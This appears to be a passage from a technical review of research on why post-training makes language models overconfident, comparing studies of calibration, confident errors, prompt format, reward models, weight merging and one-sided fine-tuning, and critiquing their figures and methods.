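Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five pairs of models on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who studied sharpening.) They generated each answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, and called an error confident if the model's confidence was at least 0.95. For example, Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan, with a confidence of 0.987.

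| Model | Accuracy, base and tuned | ECE, base and tuned | Confident errors, base and tuned | Confident answers that are right, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3%, 41.6% | 0.097, 0.378 | 97, 1,366 | 96%, 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9%, 37.9% | 0.042, 0.400 | 50, 1,768 | 97%, 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3%, 45.6% | 0.018, 0.262 | 38, 596 | 97%, 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7%, 47.6% | 0.017, 0.264 | 56, 560 | 97%, 89% |
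| Qwen3-14B | 51.0%, 43.4% | 0.066, 0.371 | 104, 2,061 | 96%, 77% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. Confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, partly because the tuned models gave many more confident answers, both right and wrong. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, confident errors rose sixteenfold, but confident right answers also rose, from 1,406 to 4,996, so the share of its confident answers that were wrong rose only from about 3% to 11%.

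A speaker who is always certain has an ECE equal to their error rate. The tuned models all had ECEs well below their error rates, so none had collapsed completely onto such a speaker. The tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.262 and an error rate of 0.54. For the other four models, the ECE was between half and two thirds of the error rate.

### How comparable the two sides are

The prompts for the base models contained an instruction and two worked examples, while those for the tuned models contained the instruction in the models' chat format and no examples. Kadavath and colleagues found that worked examples improve calibration, so part of the difference in calibration could come from the prompts.

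The measure of confidence also needs care. Huang and colleagues used the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

$$\bar p = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr)^{1/T}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token and $T$ is the number of tokens. If a three-token name has token probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 1, the model writes that name half of the time, but $\bar p$ is 0.79. The measure also ignores other phrasings of the same answer, which pushes the other way. It therefore differs from the probability of an answer that Nakkiran and colleagues estimate by sampling.

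The effect grows with answer length. A confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a whole-answer probability of 0.86 for a three-token answer and 0.57 for an 11-token answer. If tuned models write longer answers than base models, their answers can reach the same confidence threshold with a lower whole-answer probability.

A program marked the answers by removing phrases such as "Sure, the answer is" and looking for any accepted name of the correct answer. Two annotators checked 500 of the tuned models' confident errors and confirmed that 493 were real mistakes, so the count of confident errors is fairly reliable. But they did not check less confident errors or answers the program had marked right, and therefore could not detect a bias in accuracy or ECE.

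The accuracy figures conflict. In the main comparison, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy falls from 55.3% to 45.6% after post-training. In a breakdown by benchmark, it rises from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. A model can't improve on both parts of a test and get worse on the whole, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same answers. The other models in the breakdown show the same reversal. ECE rises steeply in both sets, but we can't tell from these data whether post-training preserved accuracy, as we would expect from sharpening.

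### With and without the chat format

In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues also gave the tuned models a bare prompt, consisting of "Q:", the question and "A:". The number of confident errors fell sharply:

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the overconfidence, since even without the chat format the tuned models make 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. However, removing the format eliminates 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. By this measure, the format accounts for about half of the increase in Mistral-7B and most of it in the other two models.

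Neither reading cleanly separates the effect of the weights from that of the prompt format. Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical to the base models' prompt, but in their listed templates, it lacks the instruction and the two worked examples. Giving all the models the same prompt, including the examples, would isolate the effect of the weights.

The drop also doesn't show whether the model collapsed onto the Assistant or sharpened only in conversations, because the bare prompt changes both the format and the implied speaker at once.

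### The stages of training

Huang and colleagues followed LLaMA-3.1-8B through the public Tülu 3 training sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Average answer lengths stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens, which removes most of the problem with the confidence measure.

| Stage | Confident errors | Answers with confidence of at least 0.95 | Share of those that are right | First-token entropy |
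|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.8% | 96% | 3.63 |
| Supervised | 258 | 14.4% | 92% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 24.1% | 88% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 28.5% | 87% | 1.94 |

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread across the possible first tokens, and is zero if one token has all of it. It falls at every stage of post-training. Of the 789 additional confident errors, about a quarter appear during supervised fine-tuning, 46% during DPO and 29% during reinforcement learning.

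Without an ECE, these figures don't establish that the supervised stage does more harm here than in the Mistral-7B comparison, though it appears to at first. Entropy can fall without a loss of calibration. For example, a model that has learned to begin its answer with the name itself, rather than with "The" or "It was", will have lower entropy without being more certain of the fact. The share of confident answers that are right is closer to a measure of calibration. It falls by four percentage points in the supervised stage, a modest loss about the same size as the one that follows in DPO.

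Huang and colleagues also tested a Mistral-7B line very similar to that of Nakkiran and colleagues. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall is misleading because the supervised model answered in sentences of about 11 tokens, and their less predictable wording lowers $\bar p$. With a threshold of 0.80, the supervised model made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 versus 1,341).

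The DPO model's replies were even longer, averaging 41 tokens when it was wrong. A reply of that length can have $\bar p = 0.95$ even though the model would write it only 12% of the time. The model's first-token entropy fell from 1.98 to 0.70, so its confidence in how to begin a reply rose, but the jump from 13 to 655 is a poor measure of how much its confidence in the facts rose. The Tülu 3 sequence is better evidence because its answers stay short.

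The rise during the last stage of Tülu 3 occurred with rewards that a program can verify, which don't depend on raters who like assertive prose. More confident errors after such training fit the earlier calculation, in which rewarding correct answers favours always giving the leading answer, better than an explanation based only on raters' taste for confident wording.

### Readings from inside the network

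Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the network the confidence arises. This method converts a network's internal state after each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. They followed 500 confident errors and 500 confident right answers in the tuned Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. In the base model, only 97 confident errors were available.

Up to layer 26, the most probable token was barely ahead of the second. Its lead in raw score (logit) then grew quickly to more than 4 points, making it more than 50 times as probable as the second. The model's final choice moved into first place and stayed there from about layer 28 for wrong answers and layer 27 for right ones. In the base model, this happened at almost the same depth.

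The curves show how a confident answer forms in either model, but not what post-training changed to make such answers more common. A late increase in the lead would fit sharpening that acts mainly in the last few layers, but the base model's confident answers show the same late rise. The comparison also included only answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95, so their leads had to be large by the end.

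For confident errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 6 in Mistral-7B and 5 in Qwen3-8B. On PopQA, whose questions are more obscure, the median ranks were 42 and 16. In many of these cases, the models probably never learned the fact, so no rescaling of their probabilities could recover it. Sharpening leaves the order of tokens unchanged, so a direct test of it would compare these ranks in the base and tuned models on the same questions.

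After ten rounds of DPO, Mistral-7B's internal states still contain some information about whether its answers are correct. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these states to separate confident right answers from confident errors, and its AUROC was 0.77 at layer 16 and 0.80 at layer 31. This doesn't mean that the model uses the information when it chooses an answer.

### Did discrimination fall to chance?

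Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Huang and colleagues report that it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones. Taken at face value, the near-chance result in tuned models fits complete collapse but not sharpening.

The two figures appear in one sentence, with no table for semantic entropy and no description of which answers they cover. The closest results in the tables are for a related measure, agreement among ten samples, which had an AUROC of 0.535 for the tuned Mistral-7B and 0.516 for the tuned Qwen3-8B. But these results come from 500 right and 500 wrong answers that all had a confidence of at least 0.95. If the 0.51 comes from a similar set, it excludes every answer with lower confidence.

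Such a selection can hide discrimination completely. In the two-class example after sharpening by 2.5, only the easy questions have confidence above 0.95. If we keep only those, all the answers have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.50, although it is still 0.70 over all the questions.

Even within the selected answers, other measures had a higher AUROC than agreement between samples. $\bar p$ had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B, and a measure of the spread of probability at the final layer had 0.69 and 0.73.

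The counts from the main comparison also permit a rough check across all the answers. Suppose we know only whether each answer's confidence is at least 0.95. For the tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, 49% of the right answers reach that threshold, compared with 5% of the wrong ones. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

$$0.5 + \frac{0.49 - 0.05}{2} = 0.72$$

The same calculation gives 0.67 to 0.77 across the five tuned models with the counts in the main comparison, and 0.85 or more with the counts in the breakdown by benchmark. The two sets of counts conflict, but both give values well above 0.50.

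Base models seldom reach a confidence of 0.95, so a split at that point discards most of the information in their confidence. The main counts give only 0.56 to 0.62 for these models, but that doesn't mean post-training improved discrimination. To know whether discrimination declined, we would need the AUROC over the full range of confidences, on the same questions and with the same prompts.

The figure of 0.51 therefore makes the conflict with Kadavath and colleagues look much stronger than it is. The two papers also measured different things, and adjusting the temperature can correct the calibration of a model that has lost some discrimination. Neither group reported both results for the same model. A more direct test would be to fit one temperature to the five tuned models and check whether it works on both PopQA and TriviaQA.

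### Correcting a tuned model with its base model

In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose a temperature for the tuned model that makes its confidence match the base model's. This method needs only questions, whereas fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers.

A calibrated base model's confidence can be used to set the tuned model's temperature only on questions where both models give the same answer. The two are then either both right or both wrong, so the base model's confidence is a reasonable estimate for the tuned model too. When the models disagree, the base model's confidence refers to a different answer. Including those questions makes the temperature too high and the tuned model underconfident, so Luo and colleagues leave them out. They report that the method lowers the expected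 calibration error (ECE) of a range of tuned models.

The success of a single temperature supports the view that much of the damage to calibration resembles sharpening. But sharpening alone doesn't change which letter a model ranks highest, so if the base and tuned models choose different letters for the same question, something else must also have changed. The cause could be rewards for particular answers, new knowledge, a different speaker or a different response to the prompt.

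Agreement between the models is also evidence that an answer is right. Of the answers in which a calibrated base model has a confidence of 0.7, those the tuned model agrees with are probably right more than 70% of the time. The base model's confidence may therefore be slightly too low for the questions the method uses.

### How the explanations compare

The following table shows how well each explanation fits the main observations. It combines results from different models, so an explanation that fits every row might still fail for a particular model.

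| Observation | Complete collapse, answer settled | Partial collapse, answer settled | Sharpening | Reward with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE well below the error rate | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence still separates right from wrong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One temperature largely repairs three tests | Only if accuracy is similar on all three | Unlikely | Yes | Yes, if reward advantages grow with the base model's confidence |
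| Some leading answers change | Yes | Yes | Not with lettered options | Yes |
| Supervised model better calibrated than DPO model | Only if DPO settled the answers | Only if DPO settled the answers | Yes | Yes |

Two other explanations don't need a column, because GPT-4's probabilities for lettered options did not stay calibrated after post-training. They should have stayed calibrated if post-training selected one speaker but left the model appropriately uncertain about what she would answer, or if it rewarded only confident wording.

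Of the four explanations, reward optimisation fits best, but it is also the most flexible, since different rewards can produce almost any change in the answers. Sharpening makes more precise predictions and fails only where leading answers change. Partial collapse remains possible, and its main difficulty is the shared temperature. The evidence for a shared temperature comes from one quick experiment and from the method of Luo and colleagues, which fits a separate temperature to each model and set of questions rather than testing the same temperature across several.

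### What finished models can't show

A base model and its released assistant differ in training examples, training objective, conversation format and sometimes knowledge, so comparing them doesn't show which difference caused a change in calibration. Measuring the model after each training stage helps, but each stage adds new data along with a new objective, and DPO usually starts from a model that supervised fine-tuning has already changed. None of these comparisons measures how much weight a model gives to each speaker before and after training, so even results that perfectly matched the predictions of collapse to a single speaker would be indirect evidence.

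Some of the training runs by Huang and colleagues come closer to isolating a cause. They started with the tuned Mistral-7B, trained it by DPO on 3,000 pairs of answers, and varied only the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

| Penalty weight | ECE | Confident errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.357 | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.370 | 1,595 | 47.4% |
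| 0.10 | 0.377 | 1,630 | 47.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.389 | 1,701 | 46.8% |

A weaker penalty produced a higher ECE, as the theory of reward optimisation predicts. The differences were small, probably because the model was already very overconfident and the extra training was brief.

Longer training had a larger effect. After ten passes over the same pairs, standard DPO produced 2,138 confident errors and an accuracy of 42.9%. In another run, Huang and colleagues used a loss that stopped rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers once the gap reached a cap. That model made 1,481 confident errors and had an accuracy of 47.6%. Both runs used the same examples of how an assistant should answer, so the difference came from the objective, not the character in the data. But a cap limits every kind of change that DPO makes, including any shift of weight towards one speaker, so this comparison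 can't establish whether the confident errors came from a change of speaker or from a change in the model's confidence in each answer.

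## Experiments that change the training or the speaker

More controlled experiments suggest that the tuned weights cause most of the overconfidence and the chat format adds a smaller amount. They also show that a tuned model states more confidence in an answer when the assistant seems to have given it, and that training on one side of a disagreement can leave a model almost unable to choose the other side's answers. But none shows that losing speakers causes overconfidence.

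### Separating tuning from the chat format

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU. Each tuned model was run twice, once with the base model's plain prompt (a question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:") and once in the tuned model's chat format. Because both versions of a model receive the plain prompt, comparing their results on it isolates the effect of the weights, which the bare-prompt test by Huang and colleagues could not do.

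| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat format | Error rate, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

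On average, tuning adds 13.1 percentage points to the ECE, and the chat format adds another 2.7. The chat format accounts for about half of the total increase in the two Llama models but only about 1% in Qwen3 (4B).

In the Qwen and Gemma models, much of the overconfidence remains with the plain prompt, which suggests that it isn't limited to the Assistant in conversations. It could reflect sharpening that affects all text, or a shift towards the Assistant so strong that it persists on an exam page. Sharpening can't be the only change, because it leaves the most probable letter, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. With the plain prompt, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and by 7.5 points for Gemma 3 (4B).

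In both Gemma models, the ECE is very close to the error rate. Unlike the results of Huang and colleagues, the Gemma results are therefore consistent with complete collapse onto a speaker who is always certain, but heavy sharpening would also push every confidence close to 1. An AUROC would help distinguish the two explanations, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report only accuracy, ECE and Brier scores.

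This comparison assumes that the published figures cover only each model's top answer, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they included the probabilities of all four options. If all four were included, a model that was certain of one option on every question and right on 58% of them would have an ECE of 0.21. The tuned Gemma 3 (4B) has that accuracy but twice that ECE, so the figures appear to cover the top answer alone.

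### The same answer from the assistant and from the user

In another experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept the tuned weights fixed and changed who appeared to have given the answer. They showed a model a question, placed an answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. They repeated this for all four options, so three quarters of the answers attributed to the assistant were wrong.

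The researchers measured the model's confidence in three ways. For P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of the word "true" as its confidence. For the other two, they asked it to state a percentage or to choose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and they converted the phrases to equally spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The table shows how much higher the confidence and the ECE were when the assistant had given the answer, averaged over the six open models and separately for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

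| Way of asking | Confidence, six models | ECE, six models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.076 | +0.077 |
| Percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.112 | +0.087 |
| Phrase | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.222 | +0.113 |

The averages combine results that differ widely by model and method. For Qwen3 (4B), the ECE rose by 0.411 with phrases but by only 0.002 with P(True). For Llama 3.1 (70B), it rose by 0.091 with P(True) and by about 0.02 with the other two methods.

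Since exactly one option in four is correct, the average confidence over all four should be 0.25. It was roughly 0.34 to 0.61 when the user gave the answer, depending on the way of asking, and 0.50 to 0.79 when the assistant did. Attributing answers to the user therefore reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. Confidence in some wrong answers rose from near 0 when the user gave them to as much as 0.6 when the assistant did.

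The difference also appeared when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison with open answers instead of listed options. Attribution to the assistant raised the average ECE by 0.08 to 0.14 on GSM8K, by 0.06 to 0.08 on TruthfulQA and by 0.06 to 0.18 on an open-ended version of MMLU.

They call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model implicitly trusts its own process of generating answers. They also point out that sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with users, would have the opposite effect and raise confidence in the user's answers.

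Another possibility is that the model treats the assistant's answer as evidence from a well-informed person. Suppose the model would otherwise give each of the four options a probability of 0.25, and the assistant is right on 70% of such questions, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options. By Bayes' rule, learning that the assistant chose B raises the probability of B to 0.7. This would be reasonable if the assistant were a separate person with their own knowledge. But here the experimenters chose B, so the assistant's answer is no evidence that B is correct. In ordinary use, the answer adds little evidence because it comes from probabilities the model already had.

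A third possibility is that the model has learned from text that people defend their own answers. If so, base models would show the same difference when given a transcript of two people talking. Without that control, we can't tell whether post-training created the ownership bias or strengthened an existing one. The two prompts also differ in wording as well as attribution, since the question about confidence refers to "your answer" when the assistant has answered and "the answer" when the user has.

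The experiment shows that the model's confidence depends on whose answer it is judging. It doesn't fully change the speaker, because the Assistant states the confidence in both conditions. Sharpening alone wouldn't create a difference between the conditions, though it could enlarge one that the base model already had. The result therefore gives some support to explanations that involve speakers, but only for confidence in an answer already given. In the earlier comparison, however, the models were overconfident in their choice of letter before anyone had answered.

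Asking for confidence explicitly doesn't close the gap between base and tuned models either. With P(True), the average ECE was 0.10 for the base models, 0.27 for the tuned models with plain prompts and 0.29 in the chat format.

### Averaging over different wordings

If a tuned model answers like one dogmatic speaker, asking the same question in many ways and averaging the answers might rebuild a mixture. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping from Meaning* with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version. They drew 12 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions, 1,000 from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. The 12 answers came either from one wording or in equal numbers from several paraphrases.

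They measured uncertainty by how much the 12 answers differed in meaning. They use "calibration" for how well this measure separates right answers from wrong ones, but they evaluate that with AUROC, so it is what this report calls discrimination.

| Wordings and answers to each | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 12 answers | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
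| 3 wordings, 4 answers | 0.881 | 0.828 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| 6 wordings, 2 answers | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

With a single wording, the chat model's AUROC is 0.08 to 0.10 below the base model's on the same questions. This gap is a clearer sign of lost discrimination than Huang and colleagues' comparisons of confident answers, but the chat model's AUROC is still far from the 0.50 that complete collapse would produce. Some of the loss may come from the measure, because 12 samples usually can't distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.999. A model that gives an answer a probability of 0.99 produces 12 identical answers 89% of the time, and one that gives it 0.999 does so 99% of the time. Sharpening could therefore lower the AUROC even if it kept the order of the underlying probabilities.

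Spreading the answers over six wordings closes about half the gap between the chat model and the base model. The base model gains almost nothing. Cox and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the model overfit to the exact wording of a question, so that its answers to one wording understate its uncertainty about the question's meaning.

Averaging over wordings is somewhat like averaging over speakers. Suppose the chat model chooses between two answers and always gives its choice a probability of 0.99, but chooses A for five wordings and B for the sixth. The average probability of A is then 0.83. As with the dogmatic speakers in the two-class example, the uncertainty of the average comes almost entirely from disagreement, here between wordings.

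But the Assistant answers every paraphrase, so the disagreement is between wordings, not between people. The chat model also isn't much more sensitive to wording than the base model. Cox and colleagues split the variance of the answers into parts within and between wordings, like the earlier split within and between speakers. With two wordings and six answers to each, the part between wordings was 38% of the variance for the chat model and 34% for the base model on TriviaQA, and 32% and 26% on Natural Questions. If wording had no effect, chance variation in the samples would still give about 17%.

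The experiment shows that averaging over prompts restores some discrimination, but not whether it rebuilds a calibrated mixture. As with speakers, calibration depends on whether the wordings disagree by the right amount, which AUROC doesn't measure.

Cox and colleagues also varied the system message, an instruction placed before the conversation, in tests on GPT-3.5. This comes closer than paraphrasing to changing the character, but it improved the AUROC less. A direct test would be to have the model answer as several different people, average their answers and measure the ECE.

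### Rewards for stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, examined the reward model, the network that scores responses during reinforcement learning, as a possible cause of overconfidence. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set in which one response in each pair is better, and added a line stating a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They tested ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, and Tülu 2 DPO, whose own probabilities imply a reward for each response.

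| Comparison | Response with the higher reward | ArmoRM | Tülu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better and worse response, no scores | Better | 92% | 75% |
| Better response with a low score, worse response with a high score | Better | 41% | 64% |
| The same better response with high and low scores | High score | 97% | 60% |
| The same worse response with high and low scores | High score | 87% | 59% |

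ArmoRM almost always gives a higher reward to the more confident version of the same response, even when the response is poor. A meaningless number is enough to reverse many of its judgments. The bias is much weaker in Tülu 2 DPO.

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The models with only supervised fine-tuning stated a wide range of confidence scores, while the preference-trained models mostly stated high ones. This happened with both DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. As in the Mistral-7B comparison, learning to write as an assistant can't explain the rise, because the models had already learned that before preference training.

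To test whether the reward was responsible, they changed it in two ways. In one version, they trained the reward model further so that a high stated confidence raised the reward of good responses and lowered the reward of bad ones. In the other, they kept the reward model and adjusted its output:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. When $\hat r$ is 1 above the average, stating full confidence adds 1 to the reward and stating zero confidence subtracts 1. When $\hat r$ is 1 below the average, the signs are reversed.

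Both changes lowered the ECE of stated confidence compared with ordinary PPO in experiments with Llama 3 (8B) and Mistral-7B on six datasets. For example, retraining the reward model lowered Llama's ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

The adjusted reward still doesn't favour calibrated statements. If a response has a 60% chance of scoring 1 above average and a 40% chance of scoring 1 below, the expected bonus is $0.4(s - 0.5)$. This is largest at $s = 1$, so the best policy is to claim full confidence, whereas a Brier score would favour a stated confidence of 0.6. The correction penalises confidence in responses that the model can predict will be poor, but it pushes every stated confidence towards 0 or 1. More training could therefore make the remaining overconfidence worse.

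These results favour the explanation based on confident wording. Changing how the reward treats stated confidence changes the calibration of that confidence without requiring a change of character, although one could describe the result as a more modest Assistant. The results don't explain why tuned models give excessive probabilities to lettered options.

The account of ordinary training also has a gap. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no requests for confidence scores. The bias can inflate these scores in ordinary models only if it spreads to them from other signs of confidence, such as an assertive tone. If it does, the formula for rewards with a KL penalty implies that the reward would also shift weight towards speakers who sound sure. The experiment therefore identifies one way a confident character could gain weight, but doesn't measure whether one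 did.

### Mixing the weights of the base and tuned models

Xiao and colleagues attribute poor calibration to preference collapse, their term for the excessive preference for one response described earlier. They divide models into two groups, depending on whether a model's accuracy exceeds a threshold. Further fine-tuning can restore calibration without reducing performance in one group, while the two goals conflict in the other. In their experiments, fine-tuning with calibration as an explicit goal significantly improved calibration in several models while maintaining or improving performance.

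Such a threshold must depend on what the network can compute, because correcting a model's confidence doesn't in general require changing its answers. Xiao and colleagues leave open where the threshold lies for a given network and which training methods push a model past it.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, combined the weights of base and tuned models without further training. If the share of tuned weights is 0.3, each new weight lies 30% of the way from its base value to its tuned value. Their main method follows a curve between the two models, but a plain weighted average gave nearly the same results. The table shows results for two of their models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

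| Share of tuned weights | Gemma 3 (12B), accuracy | Gemma 3 (12B), ECE | Llama 3.1 (8B), accuracy | Llama 3.1 (8B), ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 32.7% | 0.059 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 35.0% | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 36.5% | 0.049 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 37.5% | 0.054 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 37.7% | 0.064 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 37.7% | 0.191 |

For Gemma, going halfway back to the base model removes about half of the added ECE, and the merged model is more accurate than either original model. For Llama, going a tenth of the way back removes 96% of the added ECE with no loss of accuracy. But the same step lowers Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 73% to 39%.

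In the seven models for which the full path is available, the last tenth of the path accounts for a suspiciously large share of the increase in ECE on MMLU-Pro, between 19% and 96%. Calibration could really be that sensitive to the weights, but the same pattern would appear if the released assistants received prompts in the chat format while the merged models received plain ones. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier used the standard prompts of a public leaderboard, which does not rule this out. It is worth checking because Llama has the largest jump here, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat format matters most for Llama models.

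Moving the weights towards the base model could restore lost speakers, undo sharpening or reverse the effect of rewards, so the recovery of calibration fits all three explanations. The gain in accuracy is more informative, because it shows that merging does more than flatten the distribution. Hu and colleagues compare merging to averaging over many plausible models, which often improves both accuracy and calibration. The comparison is loose, because averaging networks' weights doesn't generally give the same predictions as averaging the original networks' predictions.

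They also used SimBench, which comes closer to measuring the range of speakers. It tests how well a model predicts the distribution of answers that groups of people give, for example to moral dilemmas or economic choices. The base model scored 7.7, the tuned model 18.2 and the best merged model 20.4, where higher is better. If post-training had removed most speakers, the tuned model should have done worse than the base model. However, predicting a group's answers on request probably also requires following instructions, which base models do badly. On NoveltyBench, which counts distinct ideas in open-ended responses, the tuned Gemma 3 (12B) gave less varied responses than its base model, and some merged models gave responses that were both useful and more varied.

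These results come closest to measuring speakers and calibration together. They suggest that a model can become overconfident about facts while becoming better at predicting groups of people. But variety of ideas isn't the same as variety of speakers, and merging changes everything that post-training changed.

### Training on one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues deliberately changed the range of views. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. The questions cover six such pairs. For each pair, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which gave twelve runs per model. They then tested the models on questions they had kept out of training, including all those about work and family.

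They took three measurements at each checkpoint. The default is how often the model chooses the trained side when nobody specifies a view. Steerability is the share of questions on which it follows each side when instructed to. Recognition is the share on which it can identify which answer expresses each side. These are the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the twelve runs:

| Stage | Default on the trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
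|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

In terms of the mixture, the default reflects the weight $P(a \mid x)$ of each view, while steerability reflects whether the model can still produce the right distribution $P(y \mid x, a)$ for a view that the prompt specifies. Supervised fine-tuning damaged both. The default changed first, reaching nearly 100% early in the first pass through the data.

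Preference training could separate the two. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, varying the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At every strength, the model's default view moved almost completely to the trained side. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty but fell below 25% with the weakest. Nearly all the weight can move to one view while the other remains available on request, which is collapse as defined here. With a weak enough penalty, training also damages the model's ability to represent the other view.

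The training did less damage than the multiple-choice results suggest, because the trained Llama models could still argue for views whose answers they almost never chose from a list. Dierking and colleagues removed the options and instructed the models to argue for the opposite side. Another model rated the responses on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the instruction. The score was 6.3 before training and 5.1 after.

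The recovery in the last row of the table also suggests that fine-tuning had hidden the other view more than erased it, because the additional training only had the model pick the answer that matched a description, never adopt a view. But the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between similar tasks. Several of the retrained models also put little of their probability on the two answer letters, though steerability was just as high in the five models that put at least half of it there.

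A smaller test with American survey questions had more mixed results. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 towards the majority view of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so one-sided training doesn't always make a model worse at recognising views. They ran each setting in their experiments only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

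The reinforcement learning experiments fit the theory of rewards with a KL penalty. As the penalty weakened, the default on the trained side rose from 52% to about 92%. Reversing a quarter of the preferences in the training data left a 75% majority, but the reward models still gave the majority's answer the higher score on nearly every question, and the default reached 93% with the weakest penalty. When the majority was only 55%, the default reached 70%.

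These experiments show that supervised fine-tuning can cause collapse if every example takes the same side. So the better calibration of the supervised Mistral-7B model in Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that supervised training generally preserves the mixture. But the experiments can't show a link between collapse and overconfidence, because their questions have no correct answers against which to measure calibration.

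### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures both the weight of individual speakers and calibration against truth at the same checkpoints. Dierking and colleagues do part of this by tracking the range of views throughout training, and *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) does another part by plotting calibration on MMLU for models trained from the same Llama 3.1 (8B) base with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. An experiment testing the causal claim would have to change the speakers without changing the rewards for answers, and vice versa.

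The experiment would need speakers whose properties the researchers know. They could extend Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia by inventing twenty authors with recognisable styles, each of whom answers factual questions with complete certainty and makes a known set of mistakes. The mistakes should follow rules, such as one author consistently misunderstanding a subject, so that a model can learn to predict them on new questions. Different authors' mistakes should overlap by the right amount for the average over authors to be calibrated. The researchers would train a base model on these documents and confirm that it is calibrated when the author is unknown.

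They would then train copies of this model in four ways:

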